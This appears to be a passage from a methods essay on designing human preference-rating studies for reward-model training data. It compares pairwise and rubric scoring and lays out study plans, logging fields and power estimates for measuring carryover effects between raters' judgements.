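In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people judged responses created to differ in quality, either by comparing them in pairs or by scoring them against detailed criteria written by experts. The ranking from comparisons had a correlation of 0.908 with the intended order of quality, versus 0.150 for the ranking from scores. Comparing was also faster, with a median time of 1.92 minutes versus 4.73 for scoring.

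The difference was smaller for individual judgements. The better response was favoured 66.9% of the time in comparisons and 54.2% of the time with the criteria. The two methods also involved different kinds of judgement, so context may not explain all of the gap. A fairer test of context would use the same simple question for responses shown together and responses shown separately.

Even so, the result is not a reason to avoid random order. Raters can compare two responses side by side without that comparison affecting the next one, so a developer can provide useful context within a screen and still limit carryover between screens.

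Calibration is harder to separate from carryover, because its purpose is to affect later judgements. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, the three raters first scored the same five sessions alone, then met to discuss their disagreements and agree on how to interpret the criteria before scoring the main set. This gives raters a common standard from the start of the main set, so they do not have to develop one partway through.

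When all raters start with the same calibration set, its examples can influence them all in the same direction. If the examples favour caution, all the raters may become more cautious, and averaging their labels won't reveal the shift. Eckman and colleagues describe a related problem in surveys, where people given only common examples tend to leave out less common cases. They report that labellers also sometimes rely too heavily on examples. A developer could prepare two calibration sets with different examples of the same policy and randomly assign each rater to one of them. Any difference between the two groups' later labels would show how much the examples mattered.

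### A plan for 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 comparisons between cautious and direct replies and wants both training data and an estimate of carryover. Fifty raters could each make 20 comparisons, in two sessions of ten a week apart.

| Type of pair | Per rater | Total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-in | 6 | 300 | Prompts a nearly certain choice |
| Target, directly after a lead-in | 6 | 300 | Shows whether that choice carries over |
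| Ordinary | 6 | 300 | Provides training data |
| Repeat | 2 | 100 | Measures stability |

Each rater should get six lead-in pairs on which earlier raters nearly all agreed, three where they chose the cautious reply and three where they chose the direct one. In the target pairs, the choice should be close. With 30 target pairs, ten raters would judge each, five after a cautious lead-in and five after a direct one.

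A program shuffles every session separately for each rater but keeps each lead-in with its target. It also randomises which response appears on the left. The first session contains three lead-ins, their targets and four ordinary pairs. The second contains three more lead-ins, their targets, two ordinary pairs and two repeats from the first session.

One repeat should be a close call and the other a clear case. If raters change their choice in clear cases, inattention is a more likely explanation than an unsettled preference. Two repeats are far too few to judge an individual rater, but 100 across all raters would be enough to estimate the overall rate of agreement to within about nine percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items is informative, though nobody yet knows how many are needed to improve the data.

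For each comparison, the developer should log:

- a code for the rater, the session and the position in it
- the pair, which response was on the left, and whether the pair was a lead-in, target, ordinary pair or repeat
- when the pair appeared and when the rater answered
- the answer, including any earlier version that the rater changed
- the version of the instructions and calibration examples
- any breaks, and any other rating work the person did that day.

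The form could also include a "no preference" option. In an experiment cited by Eckman and colleagues, fewer than 3% of labellers who had a "don't know" option chose it, and the overall pattern of labels did not change. The option therefore has little downside, and it lets raters without a preference say so instead of repeating an earlier choice.

The first analysis should compare how often raters chose the cautious reply in target pairs after cautious lead-ins and after direct ones. For each rater, the developer subtracts the rate after direct lead-ins from the rate after cautious ones, then averages the differences across the 50 raters. Each rater is compared with themselves, so a general preference for caution cancels out.

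If the shares were 66% and 54%, the gap would be 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 23 points. That would be evidence of carryover, but the interval is too wide to estimate its size well. The plan has about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 16 points and would often miss a true gap of 5 points, so a result near zero would not show that the raters' choices were independent.

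A negative gap would mean that raters tended to alternate. A positive gap could come from consistency pressure or, more simply, from reading the lead-in, which may have made raters think about caution. Telling these two explanations apart requires a group that reads the lead-ins without choosing. Adding that group to this study would leave only 75 target choices in each of four groups, so it is better to run a second study if the first finds a gap.

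The 400 lead-ins and repeats use 40% of the budget and add little to the reward model's training. In a collection of 20,000 comparisons, they would be only 2%. Developers may also be able to save money elsewhere. Broukhim and colleagues suggest using two raters instead of three for prompts where AI ratings of the two responses differ widely, and keeping three for closer pairs. They estimate that this would save about a third of the cost of the prompts with two raters.

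### A multi-turn study

In a multi-turn study, the developer has to separate the effect of the rater's choice from the effect of the text that follows. One way is to write four short conversations in advance. Each opens with two acceptable replies, one of which nearly everyone prefers. The popular reply is the cautious one in two conversations and the direct one in the other two.

Each of 100 raters takes part in all four conversations, one under each of these conditions:

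| Condition | At the first turn, the rater | The conversation continues from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Chooses a reply | The popular reply |
| B | Chooses a reply | The other reply |
| C | Reads both replies | The popular reply |
| D | Reads both replies | The other reply |

The developer tells raters beforehand that the conversation may continue from either reply. The Latin square shown earlier sets the order of the conditions, with 25 raters in each group, and a program randomly assigns conversations to conditions. At the third turn, all raters who see the same conversation compare the same two replies, one cautious and one direct. Both replies must make sense after either opening.

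The log needs to include everything listed for the single comparisons, plus the full text on the screen, the reply the conversation continued from, and whether the rater scrolled back to that reply.

The first analysis measures how often raters choose a third-turn reply of the same kind as the popular opening reply. If this happens more often in A and B than in C and D, choosing at the first turn has influenced the later choice. If it happens more often in A and C than in B and D, the text of the conversation has influenced the later choice. With 200 conversations on each side, either comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points.

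Condition B is especially informative because the rater's own choice conflicts with the text on the screen. If raters in B are still more likely than those in D to favour the kind of reply they first chose, the text cannot explain the difference. However, having to choose may only have made them read the opening replies more carefully, so the developer should set the same minimum reading time in all four conditions and compare actual reading times.

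These designs make conversations less realistic. Prewritten replies cannot be adapted to what a rater would have said, and few real conversations continue from a reply the user rejected.
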